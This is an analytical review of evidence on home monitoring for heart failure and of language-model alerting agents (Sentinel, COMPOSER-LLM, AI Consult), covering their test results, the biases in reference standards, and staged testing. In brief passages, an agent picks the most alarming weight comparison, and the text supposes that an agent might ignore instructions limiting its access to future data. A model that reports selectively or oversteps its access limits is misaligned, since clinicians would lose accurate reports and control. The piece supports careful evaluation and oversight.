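Three large randomized trials tested home monitoring for heart failure. None used a language model, but they show what can happen after a warning.

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the Tele-HF trial, in which patients in the monitored group phoned an automated system every day and answered questions about their symptoms and weight. Certain answers flagged the patient for staff at the cardiology practice, who reviewed the data on weekdays. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) reports the BEAT-HF trial, in which devices sent weight, blood pressure and heart rate readings, and nurses at a call centre phoned patients whose readings crossed a limit. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in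 patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) reports a German trial in which a centre in Berlin received daily readings, including a heart tracing and oxygen saturation.

| Trial | Patients analysed | Who responded | Monitored group against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | 1,653 | Staff at the patient's cardiology practice, on weekdays | 52.3% against 51.5% readmitted or dead within 180 days |
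| BEAT-HF | 1,437 | Call-centre nurses outside the patient's practice | 50.8% against 49.2% readmitted within 180 days |
| TIM-HF2 | 1,538 | Doctors and nurses at all hours, who could change medicines | 17.8 against 24.2 days a year lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays |

Kim and colleagues blame the Tele-HF result on too many alerts and no set procedure for responding. The trial's paper supports this only in part. The system flagged 29,163 answers, but the median was 21 per patient over six months, or less than one a week. Practices had to contact every flagged patient and document what they did, and a coordinating centre checked that they had. The trial had other, clearer weaknesses. A warning on Friday evening could wait until Monday, and 14% of the patients never used the system. Among those who did, only 55% were still calling at least three times a week by the end.

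In BEAT-HF, 18,531 of 221,211 readings (8%) crossed a limit. When a patient's symptoms were worrying, the nurse urged the patient to contact a doctor and notified the doctor, but the service was not integrated with the practices that treated the patients. Ong and colleagues doubt that daily weight and symptoms give enough warning before heart failure worsens. If they are right, no weight limit would have worked well, and a faster response would have helped only some patients. Only 55% of patients sent readings on more than half of the first 30 days.

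The TIM-HF2 centre had four doctors and five nurses working full time during the day, with one doctor on site at night and another on call at home. They reviewed cases 38,694 times and started 3,546 medication changes, about one for every eleven reviews. They sent 57 patients to hospital for unplanned cardiovascular care. In the monitored group 61 patients died, compared with 89 under usual care. The death rate was 30% lower with monitoring (95% confidence interval 4% to 50%). Koehler and colleagues think that timely changes to medicines, especially drugs like furosemide, explain much of the benefit.

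The contrast between the trials suggests that a warning does little good unless someone can act on it quickly. It isn't proof, because TIM-HF2 differed from the other trials in several ways. Its patients also received monthly phone calls, education and blood tests that helped staff decide whom to prioritize, and 97% of them sent data on at least 70% of days. The result was only just statistically significant. In a further analysis that followed everyone's survival to day 393, the reduction in deaths was 26% and no longer significant.

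*Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* reports that the first TIM-HF trial had the same kind of centre as TIM-HF2, with specialists available day and night, yet did not reduce deaths. For TIM-HF2, Koehler and colleagues chose patients who had been in hospital for heart failure within the past year and did not have major depression, because such patients had seemed to benefit in the first trial. A quick response is therefore probably necessary but not sufficient, and it helps most when patients are at high risk and keep sending data. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 randomized trials with 13,294 patients, also found inconsistent effects on deaths and on readmissions for heart failure.

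Round-the-clock staffing is also expensive. In *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research calls the TIM-HF2 results persuasive but says the service is likely to be expensive. Kim and colleagues present Sentinel as a cheaper way to do the reviewing. Even if Sentinel works, a clinic still needs people who can call patients and change their medicines.

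### Sentinel against simpler rules

The company AnsibleHealth built Sentinel, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Of Sentinel's 21 tools, 17 retrieve patient data, one looks up diagnosis codes, and three read, search or process files. AnsibleHealth tested it on 500 home readings that 340 of its patients had sent in over a 24-hour period. Of these, 228 came from blood pressure cuffs, 195 from pulse oximeters and 77 from scales. The patients lived in 25 US states, their average age was 70, and about a third had heart failure.

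The agent ran on past data and could not see anything dated after the reading it was assessing. It averaged 10.1 tool calls per reading, with 14.2 for readings it labelled as emergencies and 8.7 for those it labelled "not an issue". A typical run took 94.5 seconds and cost $0.34.

Three clinicians from a group of three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated each reading without seeing the agent's answer. Their majority rating was the reference standard. All three gave different ratings on 33 readings, so the main comparison covers the other 467. The majority rated 104 of these "actionable", meaning urgent or an emergency.

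Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with two sets of rules. The *fixed threshold* raised an alert if a patient crossed any one of many limits, such as a systolic blood pressure (the upper number) above 140 or a weight gain of more than 2 kg in two days. The *adaptive baseline* raised an alert if a reading was unusually far from the patient's own average over the previous 30 days.

| | Sentinel | Fixed threshold | Adaptive baseline |
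|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable readings flagged | 92 of 104 (88.5%) | 102 of 104 (98.1%) | 19 of 104 (18.3%) |
| Actionable readings missed | 12 | 2 | 85 |
| False alarms | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 59.2% | 93.9% |
| PPV | 63.9% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

The adaptive baseline did badly because it treated whatever was usual for a patient as normal. If someone's blood pressure is dangerously high every day, another high reading doesn't stand out. It also labeled a reading "not an issue" whenever the patient had fewer than ten earlier readings. As a result, it gave that label to 11 of the 24 emergencies.

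Sentinel missed ten more actionable readings than the fixed threshold but raised 96 fewer false alarms. On these numbers, the fixed threshold does better if a miss is more than 9.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. Many clinicians would consider a missed emergency far more harmful than that, but perhaps not every missed urgent reading.

That calculation assumes that staff respond equally well to both systems. The extra false alarms might cause them to overlook some of the fixed threshold's correct alerts. If they overlook more than 10 of those 102 alerts and none of Sentinel's 92, the fixed threshold loses its advantage. The study did not test how staff respond, so it does not show which system would help more patients.

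Sentinel was much better than chance at telling which patients needed attention, so it was more than a stricter version of the same rules. It flagged 92 actionable readings with 52 false alarms. If a clinic discarded the fixed threshold's alerts at random until only 52 false alarms remained, it would keep about 36 of the 102 correct alerts. A carefully tuned set of rules might narrow the gap, because the fixed threshold was unusually sensitive. A systolic pressure above 140 is common among older patients with high blood pressure.

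The fixed threshold also flagged all 24 emergencies, but it labelled them all "urgent", along with 226 other readings. A nurse with 24 hours to work through that list might reach an emergency too late. Sentinel's separate emergency level could get those patients help sooner, if its emergency labels are reliable.

Even Sentinel would create a lot of work. It rated 33.2% of the 500 readings urgent or worse, compared with 55.8% for the fixed threshold. At 1,000 readings a day and ten minutes per alert, staff would spend about 55 hours a day on Sentinel's alerts, the equivalent of seven nurses working eight-hour shifts, and 93 hours on the fixed threshold's. Kim and colleagues estimate that running the model at this volume would cost about $124,000 a year, excluding clinicians' time.

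### A weight gain that the clinicians passed over

One of Kim and colleagues' examples closely resembles Mrs. Alder's case. An 87-year-old woman weighed 72.05 kg the day after she left hospital. She took a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid, and had a history of swollen legs and breathlessness when lying down. Most clinicians who rated the reading called it "not an issue".

Sentinel made 12 tool calls and rated the case urgent. The calls showed that the patient usually weighed between 66.75 and 68.8 kg. Her oxygen saturation that day was 90%, below her usual 92% to 96%, and her systolic blood pressure had risen to 135 from a recent range of 89 to 119. Sentinel considered rating the case an emergency but did not, because she was exercising with a stable pulse and blood pressure and had gained the weight over days rather than hours. Of the two physicians who later reviewed the case, one agreed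 that it was urgent and the other rated it an emergency.

The agent reported a gain of 11.6 to 13.1 lb (roughly 5.3 to 5.9 kg). It appears to have measured from the lowest of her usual weights. The gain from the highest to 72.05 kg is only 3.25 kg. Either figure justifies a call to the patient, but a nurse should know that the agent chose the most alarming comparison.

The case supports checking the patient's history more strongly than it supports using a language model. The published fixed rules include alerts for a gain of more than 2 kg in two days and for a weight more than 2 kg above the 30-day median, so they would probably have flagged this patient too. The agent's advantage was its explanation, which told the nurse about the patient's recent discharge and low oxygen as well as her weight.

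The main comparison counts Sentinel's alert as one of its 52 false alarms because the majority had rated the reading "not an issue". Some of the other 51 may also have been justified, as may some of the fixed threshold's 148 false alarms.

### How strong the emergency result is

Kim and colleagues emphasize that Sentinel recognized 23 of 24 emergencies (95.8%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99% (95% Wilson interval). This interval assumes the readings are independent, but some came from the same patient.

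Sentinel labeled 56 readings as emergencies, and the majority of clinicians agreed with 23 of those labels (41%). If a clinic called every patient with this label within an hour, more than half of the calls would go to people the clinicians had judged less urgent.

It did worse on urgent cases, labelling only 45 of 80 as urgent. The other figures imply it rated 23 or 24 of the rest as emergencies and 11 or 12 as "monitor" or "not an issue". Overrating a case takes up staff time, but a patient underrated this way might wait up to 14 days for a review or never get one.

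The researchers also ran the agent five times on each of 100 readings. It gave the same level every time for 83 of them, and it was least consistent about which readings were urgent.

The study's settings limit each run to 120 seconds, but two of the published emergency examples took 156 and 273 seconds, and the researchers report no failed runs. They don't explain the discrepancy. A clinic that enforced the limit could cut off the agent during its longest investigations, which tend to involve the most serious cases.

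### When clinicians disagree about urgency

All three clinicians gave the same rating to only 214 of the 500 readings (42.8%). Any two of them agreed 59.7% of the time on average, and a clinician agreed with Sentinel 62.1% of the time. When clinicians rated some readings a second time, they repeated their earlier ratings in 55% to 95% of cases, depending on the clinician. One clinician rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies, and another rated 16% as emergencies.

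A different panel could therefore have produced rather different results. When the same answers from Sentinel are scored against the highest rating from any of the three clinicians, its sensitivity for actionable readings falls from 88.5% to 80.0%, and its specificity rises from 85.7% to 92.0%.

Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with individual clinicians by leaving out one clinician at a time. If the other two agreed on a reading, their answer became the standard for judging both Sentinel and the clinician left out. Sentinel recognized 39 of 40 emergencies on this test, while the clinicians together recognized 24.

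The 97.5% and the 95.8% are based on the same 24 emergencies. The 97.5% uses 40 comparisons because a reading on which all three clinicians agreed counts three times, once for each clinician left out, while a reading with a two-to-one split counts once. Eight of the emergencies must therefore have been unanimous and 16 split (3 × 8 + 16 = 40), so the clinicians fully agreed on only a third of them.

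One nurse practitioner flagged 20 of the 21 actionable readings (95%), and Sentinel flagged 19. A difference of one reading means little, but it contradicts the claim in the study's summary that Sentinel beat every clinician at recognizing actionable cases as well as emergencies. Sentinel did have the better overall balance, because the same nurse practitioner labelled only one of eight emergencies as an emergency and overrated a third of all readings.

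The clinicians also worked under unusual conditions. They saw a prepared summary of each patient's data and, although they had no time limit, spent a median of 7 to 28 seconds per reading, depending on the clinician. A nurse responsible for the patient might look longer. Sentinel did well against quick reviews of summaries, which may be how some busy clinics work, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against a careful clinician who searches the record.

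### Which disagreements the physicians reviewed

Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the majority did and 38 lower. Two physicians re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels higher, and Kim and colleagues report that none were true over-escalations.

That result depends on how the categories were defined. After discussion, the two physicians rated 11 cases at the agent's level or higher. They rated the other six above the majority's rating but below the agent's, and the study calls these "debatable" and counts them in the agent's favour. Before the discussion, one physician had rated only seven cases at the agent's level or higher. One had judged two cases to be true over-escalations, and the other had judged one case to be.

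Both physicians could read the agent's full reasoning before they decided, which may have swayed them. Normand and colleagues suspected the same effect when a clinician reviewed medication advice after seeing the model's answer. Nobody did a similar review of the 38 lower ratings. Reviewing only the cases where the agent was more cautious can show that some false alarms were justified, but it can't uncover more misses.

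In some of the confirmed over-escalations, the agent rated a normal reading, such as a blood pressure of 121/75, as dangerous because earlier readings had varied widely. Two language models, one of them the same Claude model, sorted all 105 higher ratings by cause. Large swings in blood pressure accounted for 25, and about 15 involved patients whom no clinician had contacted for weeks. The agent's instructions warned against escalating for lack of contact alone, though these patients were also medically complex.

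All eleven authors, including the six clinicians who set the reference standard, are affiliated with AnsibleHealth, which funded the study and has an interest in a favourable result. This doesn't make the results wrong, and hiding the agent's answers from the six clinicians was a real safeguard, but an outside team would need to repeat the test with other patients and clinicians. The study also did not measure whether Sentinel's alerts prevented any hospital stays or deaths.

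### Using a language model to filter alerts

A language model can also play a smaller part by checking alerts from a risk score instead of judging every patient. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It adds a language model to COMPOSER, a score that estimates every hour how likely an emergency patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours.

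A score above 0.75 always triggers an alert, and a score below 0.5 never does. Between those limits, the system works as follows:

1. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, reads excerpts from the patient's notes and looks for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a suspected bacterial infection. It answers three times for each sign, and the majority counts.
2. A separate calculator uses the signs to rank 19 conditions by likelihood. They include severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as worsening heart failure.
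3. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the model found a suspected bacterial infection.

This is not a full monitoring agent, because the model doesn't choose what to look up. But the design limits the damage from the model's mistakes, because the model can suppress an alert only when the score is uncertain.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the system on past visits to two emergency departments in San Diego. They then ran it for six weeks on live data in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden from staff. They compared it with COMPOSER alone at its usual threshold of 0.6. The last column converts their hourly false alarm rates into a daily number for 20 patients.

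| Data | System | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits | COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 17.8 |
| | COMPOSER-LLM | 72.1% | 52.9% | 4.2 |
| Live data | COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 16.3 |
| | COMPOSER-LLM | 70.8% | 58.2% | 4.1 |

The filter removed about three quarters of the false alarms with almost no loss of sensitivity. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 flagged more possible cases, and the system then used the notes to discard most of the false ones. Asking the model directly whether a patient had sepsis worked much worse, with a sensitivity of 34.4% and a positive predictive value of 35.1%.

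The real improvement may be smaller because of how Shashikumar and colleagues counted errors. The system sends an alert if sepsis ranks in the top five, but their stated rule counts an alert on a patient without sepsis as false only if sepsis ranked first. Taken literally, this rule leaves out false alarms where sepsis ranked second to fifth, although a nurse would have to respond to those too.

The study also included only patients whose score went above 0.5 at least once. If any patients with sepsis never scored that high, the results leave them out, and the sensitivity for all patients with sepsis is lower than the table shows. The language model can't catch these cases because the system never runs it on these patients. A full department would have fewer daily false alarms per 20 patients, since low-scoring patients would add to the patient count without adding alerts.

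Some of the false alarms may still have been useful. Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. A doctor might well want to see such a patient, even if sepsis never develops.

The limits of 0.5 and 0.75 may not suit other hospitals. In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, COMPOSER's PPV in emergency departments was 20.1% at the hospital where researchers developed it and 13.4% at another. A hospital that copied the limits without checking them on its own patients could get more false alarms for each real case.

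## Testing an agent before patients depend on it

A clinic that wants an agent to watch patients like Mrs. Alder can test it in five stages. The early stages are cheap and put nobody at risk, but only the last can show whether patients do better.

| Stage | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective replay | The agent works through old records as if each moment were the present | Misses and false alarms on those records | Whether the agent copes with live data |
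| Stress tests | Testers break a tool or change a fact on purpose | Whether the agent handles that problem | How often the problem occurs |
| Local shadow mode | The agent runs on the clinic's live data, and staff don't see its output | Error rates with the clinic's own patients and software | What staff would do with the alerts |
| Supervised use | Staff see the output, and a person checks each decision, including decisions not to alert | Whether the alerts fit the work and people respond | Whether patients do better |
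| Comparative trial | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the agent | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, and the effect of later models |

Published advice broadly supports this order. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends first recording a high-risk system's outputs without acting on them, and using limited releases with stopping rules set in advance. But in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues examined 25 reviews of medical AI and found little mature evidence from systems in routine use.

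### Keeping the future out of a replay

If a tester replays Mrs. Alder's 7:10 a.m. reading six months later, her record may contain a hospital admission from the following Friday, a diagnosis code that a clinician entered that Friday but dated to the day of the reading, and a medication list with a new furosemide dose. An agent that sees any of these will seem more perceptive than it is. This information leakage inflates the agent's score, and a tester can't detect it from the final answer alone.

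To keep the agent from seeing future information, the tester labels every item with the time it became visible in the record, which can be later than the event itself. The tools then return only what was visible at the simulated moment. If a nurse drew blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reported the potassium at 11:00, the result must stay hidden at 9:00. Medication lists are harder because software often overwrites them, so the tester has to rebuild each list from the history of changes.

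*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) uses a replay of this general kind. The agent assesses a patient every hour, receives the simulated time with each assessment, and has instructions that limit which information it may access. The software logs every tool call, so a tester can check whether the agent accessed data from after the simulated time. The tools should also enforce the limit by withholding that data, since an agent can ignore its instructions. Withholding it doesn't help if the test cases were in the language model's training data.

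Clinicians' own actions cause a subtler leak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured it for the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score whose inputs included antibiotic orders. The study evaluated the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays from the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the model's later predictions. Its main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

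| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model therefore often flagged patients whom a clinician already suspected of having sepsis. When clinicians did not yet suspect it, the model did no better than chance. Some of the drop in performance may have occurred because the record held fewer orders at that early point.

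Time stamps don't remove this leak, because the orders were in the record at the time. An agent that reads free text is at least as exposed to it, since a doctor may have written in a note that they are worried about sepsis. The remedy is to report separately how often the agent raised an alert before any clinician had acted.

### Stress tests and repeated runs

The MedToolFault experiments stress-test an agent's tools by injecting faults. A clinic can run its own versions by hiding Mrs. Alder's discharge summary, changing her discharge weight from 150 lb to 150 kg, or making the laboratory server reject a request.

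Testers can also change one fact in a record and see whether the answer changes when it should. Normand and colleagues made three copies of each patient's record that differed only in a line stating the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. The model's average scores for its medication advice were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, so the label made no detectable difference. The model could still perform worse for one of these groups in practice, because real patients' records differ in more than one line.

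Running an agent many times on the same record shows whether its answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. A program that always answers "not an issue" is consistent but misses every emergency. Inconsistency is more informative, because if the agent flags a reading in one run but not in the next, one of the two answers must be wrong.

When Normand and colleagues repeated their medication reviews, the model flagged patients it had initially flagged again 96.4% of the time. Patients it had not initially flagged stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time, so its decision changed in more than a third of the repeat runs on these patients. Repeated runs can therefore establish a minimum error rate but not a maximum. They also don't add new cases, so an agent run ten times on the same 30 emergencies has still been tested on only 30.

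### What to score the answers against

Every stage needs a reference standard, and the three usual ones fail in different directions.

A *majority vote of clinicians* favours ordinary practice. If most clinicians pass over a weight gain, as they did with the 87-year-old woman in Sentinel's test, an agent that does the same counts as correct. The clinicians also have only what someone wrote in the record.

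*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows that reviewers who read only the notes can rate a language model's help more highly than physicians who examined the patients. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, read a model's comments, and revised the plan. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who had examined the same patients, compared the two plans without knowing which was which and saw little or no improvement. After reading the model's comments, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that would have come back negative.

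*Hindsight review*, the method used in RealICU, can penalize an agent for missing something nobody could have known at the time. It can also credit an alarm that was only a lucky guess. One safeguard is to have reviewers judge each case twice, first without the later data and then with it.

*Later outcomes*, such as a hospital admission, can be misleading even though they look more objective. If a nurse responds to the alert about Mrs. Alder, corrects her furosemide and keeps her out of hospital, the alert counts as false because she was never admitted. The reverse problem arises when treatment is part of how the outcome is defined. A common research definition of sepsis requires that a clinician took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed doesn't count as having had it.

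The official time of an outcome can also mislead. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis used for the labels. A model that alerts one hour before the official onset appears early, but by these clinicians' average judgement it is six hours late.

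Routine codes may be unusable as the correct answers when testing an agent. Normand and colleagues compared medication reviews that doctors had coded as finding a problem with those coded as finding none. A change of medicine followed within three months in 30.8% of the first group and 30.2% of the second. Because these rates were so close, the researchers asked a clinician to judge each case instead of using the codes.

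A sensible test uses at least two of these standards. A majority vote probably undercounts misses because the voters tend to miss the same things as the agent, while hindsight review probably overcounts misses. If the agent does well by both standards, the result is much harder to dismiss than if it does well by only one.

### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose an agent catches every emergency in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, and the number of emergencies determines how far above. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent emergencies is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%:

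(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent must therefore detect about 300 emergencies in a row to show that its miss rate is below 1%.

Emergencies are rare, so testing an agent on enough of them takes many readings. Of the 467 home readings on which a majority of Kim and colleagues' clinicians agreed, 24 (5.1%) were emergencies. At that rate, collecting 300 emergencies takes about 5,900 readings on average (300 / 0.051), and a tester who wants a 95% chance of getting at least 300 needs roughly 6,450. If three clinicians each spend one minute on each of 5,900 readings, the labelling takes nearly 300 hours of their combined time.

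Most published tests are far smaller. With 24 emergencies, even a perfect score would leave a miss rate of up to about 12% possible. The medication study by Normand and colleagues had no misses in 206 cases, and its 95% interval for sensitivity still ran from 98.2% to 100%. (That interval is two-sided, which makes it slightly wider than 3/*n* suggests.)

The test is also hard to pass. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 300 emergencies without a miss (0.995³⁰⁰). If it misses one, the tester needs about 474 emergencies in total, or 9,300 readings, to support the same claim. The tester has to choose the number of emergencies beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good will eventually produce a good result by luck.

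The formula assumes that the emergencies are independent and correctly labeled. Emergencies are not independent when 300 of them come from only 40 patients. The three clinicians in Kim and colleagues' study agreed unanimously on only a third of the emergencies, and with labels that uncertain, it is doubtful that anyone can measure a 1% miss rate.

Testing an agent on a subgroup of patients takes more data. To show a miss rate below 1% in a group that accounts for a tenth of emergencies, a clinic needs 300 emergencies from that group. That means about 3,000 emergencies and 59,000 readings overall, unless the clinic deliberately samples more of those patients. Comparing two groups takes even more data, with about 2,300 emergencies needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

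Even a very large study can include too few patients from one group to show how reliable a model is for them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters, but only 32 Asian patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan and 198 across all four health systems. It found no major differences between groups beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was. But even if the model had caught all 32 cases at Michigan, its true miss rate for Asian patients there could still be about 9%.

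### The Epic Sepsis Model and local testing

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had tested it adequately. It contains no language model, but it is the best-documented example of why hospitals shouldn't rely on a vendor's figures. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

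Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. They made up only 7% of all patients with sepsis, so the model added little to what the doctors were already doing.

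Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model's performance also depended on the hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Across three independent studies pooled in the meta-analysis, the AUROC was 0.65.

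Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems after each had made this adjustment. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
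|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version improves on the old one, which ran silently alongside it and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. It kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis.

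The difference between hospitals' thresholds shows why local testing is needed. Michigan misses 40% of cases at its own threshold of 14, and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37. Its measured sensitivity also depends on which cases are counted. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. If Michigan counted them as misses, its sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 42%.

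The PPVs in the table count each hospital encounter once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many validations do this, for instance by taking each patient's highest score. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each score above the threshold within four hours, the PPV was only 2% to 4%, which is what a nurse who receives every alert would experience.

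The hospitals were already using the new version's alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis and so make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which is some reassurance. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A clinic without such a system can still test one silently before using it.

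### Shadow mode and supervised use

Shadow mode avoids that problem because nobody responds to the output. It also exposes the agent to late data, broken connections and the clinic's own codes, which a replay usually leaves out. For language models that review other models' work, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends shadow mode after retrospective tests and before trials. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for supervising clinical AI, would also use it to record how often two of its components normally agree in each hospital unit, so that later departures can trigger a review.

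Recommendations to test monitoring agents in shadow mode are much easier to find than published results from such tests. The six-week silent run of COMPOSER-LLM comes close, but that system isn't a full monitoring agent.

A clinic that runs a silent test on live patients also has to decide what to do when a hidden alert is right. In a similar situation, Kim and colleagues had a rule that if any clinician rating readings for the study considered one urgent or an emergency, it went to the care team immediately. A clinic needs a rule like this, even though acting on a case changes the outcome that the clinic might have used to score the agent.

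The largest live use of shadow mode with a language model was at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, which sends a patient's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a key part of the record. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern, and red for a safety problem that the clinician must acknowledge. Like a monitoring agent, it runs without being asked, but it doesn't fetch data or take action.

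Clinicians were randomly assigned either to see the tool's output or to work while it ran in shadow mode, with its output hidden. After the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings were leaving nearly as many unresolved as those who couldn't see them. Penda checked the warnings, found them generally sound, and started coaching its staff. Without the shadow-mode group for comparison, it would have been hard to tell that the warnings were having so little effect.

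Before this rollout, Penda audited 100 random cases from an earlier version that clinicians were already using. One case had too little documentation to judge, and none of the other 99 outputs was unsafe. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of unsafe outputs could still have been as high as about 3%. An expert panel later reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the second version and judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate and another 31 somewhat so. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because red warnings concern the riskiest cases, but the audit clearly didn't rule out unsafe advice.

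In live use, the tool also slowed down so much when many clinicians worked at once that its advice arrived too late to be useful. Testing had missed this fault, and engineers had to rebuild part of the tool. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that quality checks can't be left to later audits and user complaints. Its approach combines controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians and technical monitoring.

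### Trials of language models in care

Korom and colleagues' full study covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. AI Consult advised the clinicians, who made every decision. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had seen the advice. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When GPT-4.1 did the rating instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, which suggests some caution about using language models as judges.

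In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians who rated the errors saw only the notes, so better notes may explain part of the drop in errors, as the Nigerian study suggests. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In a later randomized trial at Penda, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested how the second version of AI Consult affected patient outcomes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025, and an expert panel decided whose treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of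 failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show a benefit, although it makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

The tool again improved the notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. No serious harm was attributed to the tool, though Agweyu and colleagues warn that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

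In all three African studies, people made the decisions with advice from the model. In Nigeria, that advice did not affect patients' treatment because a physician independently examined and treated everyone. Written records improved most reliably. None of the studies tested an agent that monitors patients between visits.

A trial for patients like Mrs. Alder should compare the agent with the fixed limits that a good clinic would use, and the same nurses should respond to alerts from both. Otherwise any benefit might come from extra staff. The trial would probably have to be larger than TIM-HF2, because the agent's advantage over sensible limits is presumably smaller than the advantage of TIM-HF2's monitoring service over usual care.

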